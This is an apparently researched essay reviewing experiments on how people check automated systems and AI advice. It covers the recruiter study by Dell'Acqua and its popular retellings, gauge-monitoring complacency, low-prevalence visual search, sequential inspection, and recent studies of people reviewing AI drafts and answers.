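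The same calculation for the 75% AI gives a catch rate of 95%, with recruiters overriding 31% of the correct advice. We can check the method using the group with the near-perfect AI. If an AI is never wrong, recruiters are right exactly as often as they follow it, and in this group the two rates are almost identical (84.8% and 84.9%).

For one recruiter's 32 applications, the estimates work out as follows. The columns don't all add up exactly because of rounding.

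| | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the AI's advice | 8.0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Errors caught | 7.6 | 2.5 | – |
| Errors missed | 0.4 | 2.3 | – |
| Correct advice overridden | 7.4 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 7.9 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

Taken at face value, this is the pattern that worries people about better AI. The 85% AI made fewer errors, but recruiters missed so many more of them that the escape rate rose from about 1% of decisions to about 7%. They also wrongly overrode the AI less often, which almost offset the increase, so overall accuracy barely differed.

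Wrongly overriding the AI did more damage than missing its errors in every group. With the 85% AI, recruiters overrode more than two correct recommendations for each error they caught.

There is reason to doubt the 95% figure, though. A recruiter who ignored the 75%-accurate AI, was right 75.4% of the time, and made mistakes unrelated to the AI's would agree with it on about 63% of candidates by chance, but the real recruiters agreed with it on only 53%. By these figures, the recruiters and the AI were hardly ever wrong about the same person, which is odd, since people and algorithms usually both struggle with the hard cases. Perhaps this algorithm made mistakes that recruiters found easy to spot, or perhaps the published figures don't fit together exactly, because the follow rates come from a regression and the paper gives the AI's accuracy only approximately.

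The estimate for the worse AI is sensitive to its accuracy. If that AI was right on 72% of the scored applications, the catch rate drops to 90%. If it was right on 78%, the formula gives slightly more than 100%, which is impossible. The estimate for the 85% AI hardly changes when its accuracy shifts by three points, but it is sensitive to the follow rate. The catch rate would be 45% if the true follow rate was two points higher, and 58% if it was two points lower.

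Even a real drop in the catch rate wouldn't prove that recruiters paid less attention, because the better algorithm's mistakes may have been harder to spot. Checking this would require knowing how the recruiters without AI judged the same candidates, which the paper doesn't report.

### Experience and learning

Dell'Acqua calls it crucial that more experienced recruiters drove the results. Recruiters counted as experienced if they agreed, in a questionnaire after the task, that they had considerable experience of recruiting (72% did) or some experience of AI advice in recruiting (30% did). The table shows how many percentage points each AI added to the share of correct decisions, compared with similar recruiters without AI.

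| | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less recruiting experience | 0.4 | 2.5 | 16.8 |
| More recruiting experience | 3.1 | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| Less experience of AI advice | 1.9 | 2.3 | 14.3 |
| More experience of AI advice | 4.6 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

Experienced recruiters gained more from the worse AI and less from the other two, as one would expect of people who trust their own judgment and often override advice. But only 49 recruiters had less recruiting experience, or about 12 in each group, and the paper doesn't test whether the differences between more and less experienced recruiters are statistically significant. Going by its standard errors, they may not be. With the 75% AI, for example, the gap is 2.7 points, with a margin of error of about six points.

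The evidence for learning is weaker still. Recruiters with the worse AI led the group without AI by 3.3 points in the first 16 scored applications and by 3.1 in the last 16, although the abstract says they learned to work with it and improved. For recruiters with the 85% AI, the lead went from 1.9 points to 2.5. The body of the paper describes these changes as minimal. The recruiters with the worse AI did get faster, and the additional time they took per application fell from about 12 seconds to 8.

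### How the story changed in the retelling

Many people know the experiment from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*. In an extract, *Why great AI produces lazy humans*, Mollick (2024) writes that recruiters with high-quality AI became "lazy, careless, and less skilled in their own judgment". He adds that they missed some brilliant applicants and made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI or none.

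Mollick's comparison with recruiters who had no AI is wrong. Recruiters with the 85% AI were right 2.1 points more often than those without AI, although that difference could also be due to chance. The paper also doesn't report which candidates anyone missed. Mollick writes that recruiters with the 85% AI blindly followed it, but they rejected its advice for about a quarter of candidates. He leaves out the group with near-perfect AI, which made the best decisions and so contradicts the simple lesson that great AI makes people worse.

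The Human Shift's newsletter article *Are You Falling Asleep at the Wheel?* goes further in the same direction. It describes three groups instead of four and says recruiters with "the best AI" performed worse because they stopped thinking. It also says they reviewed fewer details, though the clicks show no clear difference.

*Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* comes from Harvard's HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua is a researcher. It includes all four groups, but it calls the results "clear and striking" and says that recruiters with the worse AI learned its weaknesses and improved.

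Some of the errors in the retellings come from the paper's abstract, which states without qualification that recruiters with better AI were less accurate, and also makes the claim about learning. Only the tables show that the difference in accuracy is one percentage point and that there is no difference in learning.

### Would the recruiters have done better asleep?

Jason Collins, who writes about behavioural science, made the most direct criticism in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). He points out that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations. Using their own judgment, they were right 74% of the time. Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI were as accurate as the AI would have been alone. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

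Even when confidence ratings are counted, the recruiters with the 75% AI did worse than the AI would have done alone. Collins couldn't tell from the paper how the AI would have scored on the ten-point scale, but we can work it out from the scoring rule. Someone who always accepted this AI's advice and always claimed to be extremely confident would score 10 three-quarters of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 7.75. The recruiters averaged 7.37.

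This objection is hard to answer. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, and four practice rounds without it had given them some idea of their own accuracy. With the 85% AI, the sensible policy was to accept nearly everything, which would also have saved time. By that standard, they checked too much, or at least acted too readily on what they found.

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports a similar case of people rejecting good advice, in an experiment on whether people use AI less because of how it makes them look. Participants knew that the AI's advice was 85% accurate, but the treated group followed it 4.5 percentage points less often than the control group, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points to 78.2%. The answers they substituted were right only about a quarter of the time. Professional recruiters may also feel that a client is paying for their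 judgment rather than their agreement with a machine, though nobody asked them about this.

There is still a case for keeping recruiters involved. If recruiters using the 85%-accurate AI had caught the same errors without overriding any of its correct advice, they would have been right about 93% of the time. They evidently had knowledge the algorithm lacked, but they couldn't tell when to rely on that knowledge.

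Collins also notes that the groups read different descriptions of their AI. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while those with the worse AI read that it had performed "well" and made "some". He suspects that the percentages had no effect but that the wording might have had one. If so, a more modest description of the better AI might be enough to keep people alert.

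The experiment can't separate these possibilities. A third is that recruiters with the worse AI slowed down because they kept getting bad advice. They saw an average of eight wrong recommendations in the scored applications, compared with about five for the other group.

These doubts concern the reason for the difference in time. The difference itself looks solid, because it is large compared with its margin of error, survives the additional adjustments, and appears in both halves of the session. Collins expects the accuracy result to fail in a replication but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort, although effort as measured by clicks shows no clear difference to replicate.

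### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication or a later version of the paper. The closest test used a different task. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether 30 statements from Wikipedia were true. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and could look things up online. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance at a further $20.

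People did make less effort when the AI's estimate was more confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it gave a 50% chance. But this effect was too weak to make better information harmful. When the AI put the probability at 24%, people judged about 73% of statements correctly, and at 81% they judged 79% correctly. If a less precise AI had given the average of those two estimates for both groups of statements, people would have been right only about 63% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that more precise estimates reduced accuracy anywhere in the range, so they conclude that people who make the final decision should see the AI's full estimate. They contrast this result with Dell'Acqua's finding.

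The two studies don't directly contradict each other. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI's confidence varied between statements, so people could see which advice was doubtful and adjust their effort, which they did. Each recruiter had only a single figure for the AI's overall accuracy and a remark that its mistakes were on close calls, so it was less obvious which advice needed more effort.

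The fact-checkers shared the recruiters' main weakness. When the AI was fairly confident that a statement was true or false, they would have been right more often if they had agreed with it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves, since the fact-checkers gave the AI's estimates about the right weight. But when the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, the fact-checkers were right 62% of the time, so removing them would have made those answers worse. Collins's advice to remove people therefore fits the statements the AI was confident about better than those it was unsure about.

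*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a lie-detection experiment, varied the quality of the AI, as Dell'Acqua did. People judged whether someone was telling the truth, received advice from a low-, medium- or high-quality AI, and then gave a final answer. Only some knew how good the AI was. Final accuracy generally rose with the quality of the AI, but among people who knew the quality, as the recruiters did, those with the high-quality AI did no better than those with the medium-quality one. This gives some support to the idea that people waste part of an improvement in AI, but not to the idea that a better AI leaves them worse off.

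*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) comes closer to the recruiters' work, since its participants also screened résumés. It varied the racial bias of the AI's recommendations but not their accuracy. Without AI, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. With it, their choices closely tracked the recommendations, whichever group the AI favoured and however strongly.

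## Laboratory studies of people watching reliable machines

A wrong decision by one of Dell'Acqua's recruiters could come from poor attention or from an honest misjudgment. Psychologists who study automation have mostly used errors that anyone can recognise, such as a pointer that has drifted off the centre of a gauge, so someone who misses one probably wasn't looking, or wasn't looking carefully.

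### Four gauges and a joystick

In the standard task, a person does some work by hand while a computer does another job and sometimes fails. The best-known version is a simple flight simulation. Participants use a joystick to keep a target centred, switch pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and watch four gauges that the computer monitors. When a pointer shifts off centre, the computer normally turns on a red light and corrects the fault within four seconds. If the computer misses the fault, a green "OK" light stays on, and the person has ten seconds to notice and press a key.

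Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave this simulation to 40 people in two experiments, each with four half-hour sessions. For some participants, the computer detected a constant share of faults, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant share were catching far fewer of the faults the computer missed than those with the switching share.

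*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the first of the two experiments. Each of the 24 participants faced 16 faults in every ten-minute block. At the high reliability level, the computer dealt with 14 faults and left two to the person, an error rate of 12.5%. At the low level, it dealt with nine and left seven, an error rate of 44%. After the fourth block, people whose computer's reliability changed were catching more than 80% of its failures, while the catch rate stayed low for those whose computer's reliability was constant.

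One of the unchanging computers missed seven faults in 16, yet people were not significantly more likely, statistically, to catch its failures than those of the better one, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. These results therefore don't prove that we stop watching a machine once it nearly always works, though many people think they do. Merritt and colleagues later summarised the 1993 paper as showing that complacency was greatest when reliability was both high and constant, but the 1992 report found an effect only of constancy. That report can't rule out an effect of the level of reliability, because only six people had each unchanging computer and those with the better one saw just two failures per block.

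If people catch the same share of failures at both levels of reliability, the more reliable computer is safer. For example, if they catch half, they miss one failure every ten minutes with the more reliable computer and three or four with the less reliable one.

To explain why constancy might matter, the researchers borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. The set-up may also have contributed. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would handle the gauges, although they added that it was not completely reliable. When someone missed a failure, the fault disappeared after ten seconds, so a person who was not watching would rarely find out and could easily come to think the computer was better than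 it was. In that case, checking less causes over-trust as well as resulting from it.

For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the computer's fault detection off. People who had worked with the unchanging computer then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the others. They had also gained nothing measurable by neglecting the gauges, since their tracking and fuel management were no better. (Whether they watched less than they should have is a separate question.)

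The 1993 paper also found that when the gauges were the only task, people caught the computer's failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether its reliability varied. The problem appeared when people had something else to do. Merritt and colleagues therefore describe complacency as a shift of attention from the automated job to the manual one. They cite eye-tracking studies in which people who missed failures had looked less at the automated display. But two attempts they cite to solve the problem by putting that display in the middle of the screen both failed.

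### Later tests of reliability

Later experiments had conflicting results on whether people catch a smaller share of failures as machines get more reliable. Merritt and colleagues cite one in which people caught more failures at lower reliability, but still fewer than people who monitored the system without a computer's help.

*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) found almost no effect of reliability. Ninety-six people watched three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, and they caught about the same share of failures on each. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among the three. They seem to have treated the displays as one system, so the result may not apply to someone watching a single display that is 95% reliable. As in the 1993 paper, people caught fewer failures when they were busier.

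The type of failure mattered more than the automation's reliability. People overlooked misses, where the automation failed to report something that was there, about two and a half times as often as false alarms. *Near-Perfect Automation* reports a similar gap when failures are extremely rare. In its experiment, 73 people watched three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, and the automation made one miss and one false alarm. The miss was identified by 34% of participants and the false alarm by 67%. A miss, like an omission in a draft, gives people no reason to look because, unlike a false alarm, it doesn't point to anything they can inspect.

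A catch rate of 34% is low, but the study had no comparison group with less reliable automation, so we can't say how much of the problem came from the automation being nearly perfect. Each participant also had only one chance to catch each kind of failure.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also tested whether people would notice a single failure, over three sessions in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand and monitored several displays. According to Merritt and colleagues, people who trusted the system more monitored it less effectively. Trust may have reduced their checking, but people who overlook a machine's failures also have less reason to distrust it, so the correlation alone doesn't show which came first.

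### Long sessions

Psychologists disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement, the basis of Bainbridge's half-hour limit. One group proposed in 1997 that people grow mindless and withdraw their attention from a dull task. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tested that idea by measuring how much workload and stress people felt during two kinds of vigilance task. They concluded that watching takes effort, and that people can sustain only so much of it. On that view, telling a tired reviewer to try harder won't help for long.

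The decrement doesn't explain the main result with the gauges, because both groups worked for the same length of time and only one kept catching failures. People who had only the gauges to watch also did well in half-hour sessions, although failures probably came often enough to keep them occupied, whereas Bainbridge had in mind watching during which almost nothing happens.

People may also check faster over a long session without missing more. In the first of two inspection experiments by Dietlind Cymek, described below, participants spent about an hour searching images for targets. The average time per image fell from 8.8 seconds in the first quarter to 6.9 in the last, but the number of targets they found did not fall significantly. Practice may have made them quicker, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest decline.

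### When there is rarely anything to find

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It can appear without any automation. According to earlier work cited in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* (Miyazaki, 2015), it does not come from declining vigilance. Miyazaki measured the effect with a mock baggage check. One hundred students looked at screens of six objects and pressed one of two keys to report whether any was a tool, such as a hammer or a saw. Tools appeared on 2%, 10% or 50% of the screens. The students read a message stating which rate to expect, and they learned after every answer whether it was correct.

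The table gives the results for sessions without a camera. The miss and false-alarm rates come from Miyazaki, and the other two columns are calculated from those rates.

| Screens with a tool | Share of tools missed | Escape rate | False alarms on screens without a tool | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 1.9% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 33.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

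Students missed about one tool in 16 when tools were common and one in three when they were rare. Over-trust can't explain much of this increase, because the students knew the true rate. The escape rate still fell at each step, because the number of tools fell faster than the miss rate rose. Between the first row and the last, the number of tools fell by a factor of 25, while the share missed rose by a factor of five. If people reviewed AI drafts in the same way, better drafts would still produce better finished work.

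Researchers have proposed three causes of the effect, which can operate together. One is that people want more evidence before they answer "target". Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such answers, separates *sensitivity* (d′), how well someone can tell targets from other things, from the *criterion* (c), how much evidence they require. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a higher one means more reluctance to report a target. The miss rate is then

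miss rate = Φ(c − d′/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When tools became rare, the students' average sensitivity barely changed, from 3.63 to 3.45, but their average criterion rose from 0.19 to 1.24. Putting the figures for rare tools into the formula gives a miss rate of 31%, close to what Miyazaki observed. With the same sensitivity but the criterion from the 50% condition, it would have been about 6%.

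With that more lenient criterion, the students would have found about five more tools in 1,000 screens with 20 tools among them, but they would also have raised about 26 more false alarms. The stricter criterion therefore reduces the total number of wrong answers, and it does harm overall only if missing a tool is more than about five times as bad as raising a false alarm, as it surely is at an airport. A reviewer of AI drafts faces an equivalent trade-off between missed errors and wrong overrides, and the right balance depends on how much harm each one does.

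People may also quit the search early. Someone has to look at every object to be sure there is no tool on a screen, so correct "absent" answers normally take longer than correct "present" ones. That was true when half the screens had a tool. At 10% and 2%, the students were faster to answer "absent", which suggests that they sometimes stopped before they had looked at everything. Quitting early involves less effort, whereas someone with a strict criterion might search just as long and then dismiss a doubtful object. The two are hard to separate because a person who quits early will also answer "absent" more often, so some of the apparent change in criterion may be early quitting.

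The remaining cause is habit. A person who has pressed the "absent" key dozens of times in a row may press it again even after seeing the target. If this habit caused most misses, letting people correct their last answer should prevent most of them. Miyazaki cites one experiment in which a correction option did eliminate the low-prevalence effect, but later work with more difficult searches found that it helped only marginally. Habitual key presses may therefore explain many misses when targets are easy to see, but not when they are hard to find. Clicking "approve" on one AI draft after another could become a similar habit, and an undo button would help only people who had noticed the error.

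Miyazaki tested whether being watched would reduce misses. In one of two sessions, cameras filmed the students from in front and behind, and the experimenter told them that a stranger would later analyse the recordings. Filming reduced the miss rate from 33.4% to 30.7% when tools were rare, from 19.0% to 16.5% at the middle rate, and from 6.3% to 6.0% when they were common. The effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). The students took no longer to answer and their sensitivity didn't clearly improve, so they seem to have become slightly more willing to report a tool.

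Miyazaki also cites an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets after a short run with many targets and feedback on their answers. This result is relevant to whether planted errors can keep reviewers alert.

### Checking after someone else has checked

A person who reviews an AI draft knows that a fairly reliable worker has already gone over the material. In gauge monitoring, the person and the computer watch at the same time, but hospitals and airports often have two people check the same item in turn. The second person may put in less effort because the first has already looked. This is a form of *social loafing*, which means working less hard in a team than alone.

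In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested this with simulated breast X-rays. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, using the mouse to sharpen one small area at a time, and tried not to mistake an F for it. Only 10% of the images contained an E. Some participants worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second member of a pair. The partners were not really connected, so Cymek could control what the second inspectors saw.

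In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspectors knew that someone had already searched the images but couldn't see what that person had found. They searched for about as long as people working alone and found about as many targets, so merely knowing about an earlier check did not make them try less hard.

People working alone found about 40% of the targets, while pairs found 71% when Cymek pooled the first and second inspectors' finds. That is slightly more than the roughly 64% expected from two independent people who each find 40%. The pairs also spent almost twice as long on each image (15.3 seconds against 8.0), and Koopman's search formula would predict about 62% from the extra time alone.

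In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw red squares around the targets their partner had supposedly found. For the first three-quarters of the images, Cymek marked every target correctly. The last quarter contained nine targets but no marks, as if a reliable colleague had become tired or distracted.

| | Working alone | First inspector | Second inspector, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
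| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Share of the last nine targets found | 36% | 44% | 34% |
| False alarms per person | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors. This was partly because the first inspectors, who knew that a partner would see their marks, took longer than people working alone. The difference in time between second inspectors and people working alone was not significant, and neither were the differences in targets found. With 19 people in each group, the experiment could detect only large effects, so a moderate loss of effort remains possible.

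The second inspectors caught only 34% of the targets that their reliable partner had overlooked, mainly because the search was difficult. People who had no partner to rely on caught only slightly more. Without that comparison, an observer might easily have blamed complacency.

Seeing a partner's marks also made false alarms much rarer. Cymek did not plant any false marks for the second inspectors to remove, so the experiment shows how well people find what an earlier check missed, but not how well they reject errors it added.

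Earlier experiments did find a loss of effort. Cymek describes one in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner checked substantially less and caught fewer defects. They did not put the saved effort into their other work. When they couldn't see the ratings, their effort didn't drop. Cymek suspects the loss was so much larger than in the X-ray experiment because of the additional tasks. That would match what happened with the gauges, but the chemical and X-ray experiments differed in other ways too.

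In studies using a simulated chemical plant, people who cross-checked an automated system in pairs each checked less than people working alone. In one of these studies, the number of decisions checked by at least one member of a pair was not significantly higher than the number checked by a person working alone.

The second inspectors in the X-ray experiment may have known that they were taking less care. Asked on a seven-point scale whether they had tried as hard as they would have alone, they gave an average of 5.2, compared with 6.1 for the first inspectors (p = 0.051). Cymek takes this as a sign that the second inspectors deliberately chose a different strategy, such as a quick check. That would mean they were saving effort, but a borderline result from self-reports is weak evidence.

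### Displays and drafts

In the experiment most similar to reading an AI draft, which Cymek mentions only briefly, people checked a document for errors. The second reader spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed the document, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable. The readers had no other task, so the effect doesn't require multitasking, though multitasking may strengthen it.

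People may be influenced more by their experience of a partner's work than by the partner's reputation. In a study of inspecting copper parts for cracks and other flaws, some second inspectors were told in advance that their partner was highly experienced. The partner found only 66% of the flaws, and these inspectors found as many as those who had been told nothing about the partner's experience. A reviewer who keeps finding mistakes in an AI's work may likewise pay little attention to claims about its accuracy. But reviewers can learn this way only if they notice mistakes, and a very good AI will make few for them to notice.

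Reading a draft also differs from watching a display. The reader has no ten-second limit and can go back to a doubtful sentence. But a reader who reads every word of a draft attentively may still miss an error unless they know the right answer or look it up, whereas anyone can recognise a hammer or the letter E on sight. A separate experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues gives some indication of how much this matters. Participants had to report small irregularities in whichever task the computer was doing. They noticed 50% of them in tracking and 40% in the gauges, but only 25% in fuel management, a more complicated task in which the irregularity was a pump that switched off late. These figures are rough because there were six people per task and the reports relied on memory.

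People reviewing AI drafts also get less feedback than the students in Miyazaki's study, who learned at once whether each answer was right and still missed a third of the rare tools. A physician who approves a faulty discharge note may never hear about it, so reviewers have less chance to discover that they have been checking too little.

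## Experiments with AI answers and drafts

Experiments with language models are closer to office work than those with gauges and mock baggage, because participants have to judge sentences. To test whether better AI makes people check less, a researcher has to vary the quality of the AI and record what people do before they accept an answer. Many experiments instead give everyone the same wrong answers and count how many people accept them. Accepting an error doesn't show whether the person checked, as with the physician in Seoul who left the invented splint in a note. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies that examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six of them also examined whether people checked it.

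### An assistant that suddenly went wrong

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people in the US and UK about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the Titan submersible disaster. In each of three rounds, participants got three questions and three YouTube videos that contained the answers. About a third of the participants had only the videos. The rest could also question an AI assistant that had processed the videos. For half of those with the assistant, the researchers secretly changed its instructions before the last round so that it gave confident, plausible but wrong answers, which raised its error rate from about 3% to about 91%.

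The researchers logged which videos people opened and whether they played the part with the answer. The shares below come from those logs and cover all answers in each group.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate throughout: used only the AI | 29% | 44% | 50% |
| Accurate throughout: asked the AI, then opened a video | 12% | 12% | 10% |
| Wrong in round 3: used only the AI | 34% | 48% | 46% |
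| Wrong in round 3: asked the AI, then opened a video | 12% | 12% | 18% |

While the assistant was accurate, people increasingly relied on it alone to answer questions. Boredom with the videos explains little of this, because people without AI watched the relevant footage for 76% of questions in the first round and 74% in the last.

People checked more and worked more slowly when the assistant started giving wrong answers, even though nobody had announced the change. When they began an answer by asking the AI, they went on to open a video 29% of the time, compared with 17% in the group whose assistant stayed accurate. With short videos, people with the accurate assistant were about 15% faster in the last round than people without AI, while those with the inaccurate assistant were 1.5% slower.

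But the response was small for such a large change. Among people who hadn't watched the relevant footage, those with the wrong assistant got about 20% of answers right, compared with roughly 50% for those without AI. Among people who had watched it, the wrong assistant lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points. People chose whether to watch, so those who did may have been more careful and more accurate anyway. Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

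It is hard to call this careless, because the assistant had been right about 94% of the time in the first two rounds, and even a calibrated person would have expected few errors in the third. Møller and colleagues similarly say that their results reflect trust built up earlier. The experiment shows how people respond when a good AI fails without warning, and they might treat an AI that had always been poor quite differently.

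### Editing better and worse drafts

Successive AI systems usually differ less dramatically, and Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) studied a more ordinary difference in quality in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*. They asked 30 beginners to write audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Each person described five two-minute videos: one from scratch, two by editing plain drafts that an AI had produced from the instruction "describe the scene", and two by editing better drafts. For the better drafts, the AI also had professional guidelines, a transcript of the soundtrack and its own descriptions of earlier scenes.

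| | From scratch | Plain draft | Better draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per video | 38.4 | 31.0 | 13.9 |
| Workload on easy videos (0–100) | 42 | 37 | 29 |
| Deletions per video | – | 11.3 | 1.1 |
| Text edits per video | – | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| All changes per video | – | 23.4 | 5.3 |
| AI's share of the final version | – | 67% | 93% |

People put less work into the better drafts, mostly because there was less to fix. Of the lines they deleted from the plain drafts, 83% repeated a nearby line and 3% were untrue. They made less than a quarter as many changes to the better drafts but spent 45% as long on them, so the time per change roughly doubled. Some of that time went to watching the video, which takes the same time however good the draft is and is also how editors check descriptions. These figures measure editing effort and can't show whether people checked less.

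Both drafts of a cooking video left out an on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, which allows a rough comparison of catch rates. Five of the eight people with the better draft added the instruction, compared with one of the six with the plain draft. This is the opposite of what one would expect if good drafts made people careless. Do and colleagues suggest that people can overlook even obvious omissions when a draft needs a lot of other work. This fits the gauge experiments, where people missed failures when they had something else to do. With only 14 people, though, a gap this large would often arise by chance (p ≈ 0.14, Fisher's exact test).

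Of the 16 people who wrote the description from scratch, 14 included the baking powder, so even the better draft may have led a few people to leave out something they would have noticed on their own.

Editors usually didn't correct subtler mistakes. The better draft for an origami video had an instruction to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed 90, and only one of 13 editors (8%) corrected it. Only two of 15 (13%) changed a line that put a circle in the wrong place on a diagram of a neuron. These rates come only from the better drafts, so they don't show that higher quality made editors less alert. Both errors were also hard to notice without looking closely, and noticing the neuron error required some knowledge of the subject.

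### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

People can adjust their checking to the draft error rate only if they have some idea of what it is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people get that idea from experience with an AI. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, logic, probability and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had instructed the assistant which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

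The table shows how many participants adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question. The first two columns come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students, where the fifth question was one they had been unsure about. The last two come from a third experiment with 203 students, where the fifth question was one they had answered correctly and confidently, so switching was always a mistake.

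| Assistant's record so far | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Sure, with feedback | Sure, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | – | – |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

People who were told the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the good assistant more than the bad one. Without this feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference (the gap between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant). Trust was high from the start and mostly fell when people saw evidence of errors, rather than building up gradually.

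People without feedback still noticed some of the errors. In the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. They had been confident about those questions, so they probably knew enough to resist some of the bad arguments. But this didn't make them more wary on the fifth question.

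Saving effort can't explain all of this. When there are only two possible answers, an assistant that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can pick the other answer. Yet 61% of the unsure participants who received feedback adopted the assistant's answer after seeing it fail four times out of four. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the assistant still influenced some participants.

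The experiment measured whether participants accepted the assistant's answers, not whether they checked them. The researchers told participants not to consult outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so. A participant who doubted the assistant could only think harder or ask it more questions.

Reviewers of AI drafts often get no more feedback than the people in the second column. If they respond the same way, their trust won't change much when an AI gets better or worse. A reviewer who starts out trusting an AI too much might therefore become better calibrated just because the AI improves.

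### When errors cost money

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) earlier suggested that people rely too much on AI because checking takes more effort than it seems worth. Their participants solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this experiment also measured acceptance, specifically whether people accepted the AI's wrong predictions. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, people should check more when checking is quick or when errors have serious consequences.

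The video experiment gives some evidence on the first prediction, because the researchers randomly gave people either short videos (under a minute) or longer ones (one to five minutes). In the last round, people with the accurate assistant answered using only the AI for 42% of questions with short videos and 59% with long ones. The assistant was about equally accurate for both (91% and 89%), so people seem to have skipped more checks on long videos because those checks took longer.

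Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied the consequences of errors. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Some groups could ask for the AI's answer, and everyone could always say they didn't know.

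In one experiment with 812 people, half played for money, gaining 10 cents for each correct answer, losing 10 cents for each wrong one and getting nothing for "I don't know".

| | AI, no money | AI, money | No AI, no money | No AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times people asked the AI (out of six) | 5.4 | 4.9 | – | – |
| Correct answers | 10% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| "I don't know" | 1% | 2% | 17% | 21% |
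| Confidence (0–100) | 76 | 74 | 30 | 38 |

When money was at stake, people asked the AI less often and were right more often. In another experiment, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Money still raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14% among people who saw the AI's answers, so some of them must have rejected advice they had already read. They may have relied on memory or looked the answer up, but Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record which. The experiments therefore measure whether people used the advice, not how much effort they put into checking it.

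A response to money favours the effort-saving explanation, because an extra 10 cents would not improve the work of someone who can't keep paying attention or someone who is certain that the AI is right. But many people who trust the AI too much are not certain it is right, and they would respond too. In the search model Lijo used, doubling the saving from a caught error adds about 3.5 minutes of checking when an error takes five minutes to find on average. It adds the same 3.5 minutes if the reviewer thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are, as long as the reviewer was already checking a little. So a response to money shows that people weigh effort against the benefits of checking, but they may still be badly wrong about those benefits.

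People may also still be saving effort even if paying them for correct answers only partly reduces their errors. In the same model, doubling the saving from a caught error only halves a calibrated reviewer's escape rate. People who gain 10 cents for a correct answer may reasonably make only a modest effort to find it.

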